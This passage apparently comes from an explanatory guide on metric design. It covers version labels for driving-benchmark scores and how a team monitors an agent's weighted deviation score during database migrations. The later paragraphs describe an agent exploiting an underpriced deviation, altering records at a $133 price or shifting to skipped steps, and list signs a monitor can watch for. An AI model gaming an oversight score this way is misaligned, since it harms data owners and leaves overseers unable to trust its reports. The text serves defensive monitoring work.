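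Every score also needs a version label that identifies the weights, ranges, value functions and budget behind it. The driving results show how quickly scores become impossible to compare. On the same 20 routes, versions of TransFuser++ that hadn't trained on the test town scored 1.08 under version 2.0 when they drove on, 3.73 when they stopped early, and 2.12 on the per-kilometre score. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 4.44 for the model under the version 2.1 formula. The model completed less of the distance in those tests, 39% compared with 50%, so the rise from 1.08 to 4.44 doesn't mean that it had become four times as good.

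The old rules also stay in use for years after a correction. *Safety2Drive* (2025) uses the version 2.1 formula, while *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) still multiplies the old factors. Even under the old factors, a detail of the procedure can change the result. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that one model scored 65.89 when slow driving counted against it and 73.86 under a protocol that measures speed separately and allows more time. In CARLA's own instructions, the sample result on both versions' pages gives a penalty of 0.8 to a car that ran one red light, although the rules on those pages give 0.70 and 0.71.

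The team should also watch which deviation makes up most of the score. In run P, changed records made up 59% of the score. In the run that exploited the $133 price, they made up all of it. If one deviation's share rises over several months, or if scores start to cluster just below 0.20, the agent may have found a deviation that is priced too low. There can be innocent explanations, such as a messier database, so the team should check whether the runs with the most changed records are also those that saved the most work. It should also pick a few changed records each month and find out what they actually cost.

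Some changes need only arithmetic. If the range for records changes, the team can calculate new weights that keep the old prices. It should go back to the people who set the weights and ask them again when:

- the audited cost of a deviation falls outside the range of prices they agreed on, as $500 does when the range was $20 to $133
- the agent causes a kind of harm that they hadn't considered, such as exposing a record instead of altering it
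- approvers keep overruling the monitor in the same direction
- one deviation fills most of the budget and nobody can explain why
- the team replaces the agent's model or gives it new permissions, because a more capable agent may find savings that the old one missed
- a score that the team used only for reports becomes a target for planning or training.

The last of these is easy to overlook because none of the numbers change on the day it happens. Before an agent plans with new or revised weights, the team should let it plan a migration on a copy of the database and see which deviation it chooses. If the agent has only switched from changing records to skipping steps, the team should check the weight on skipped steps in the same way.
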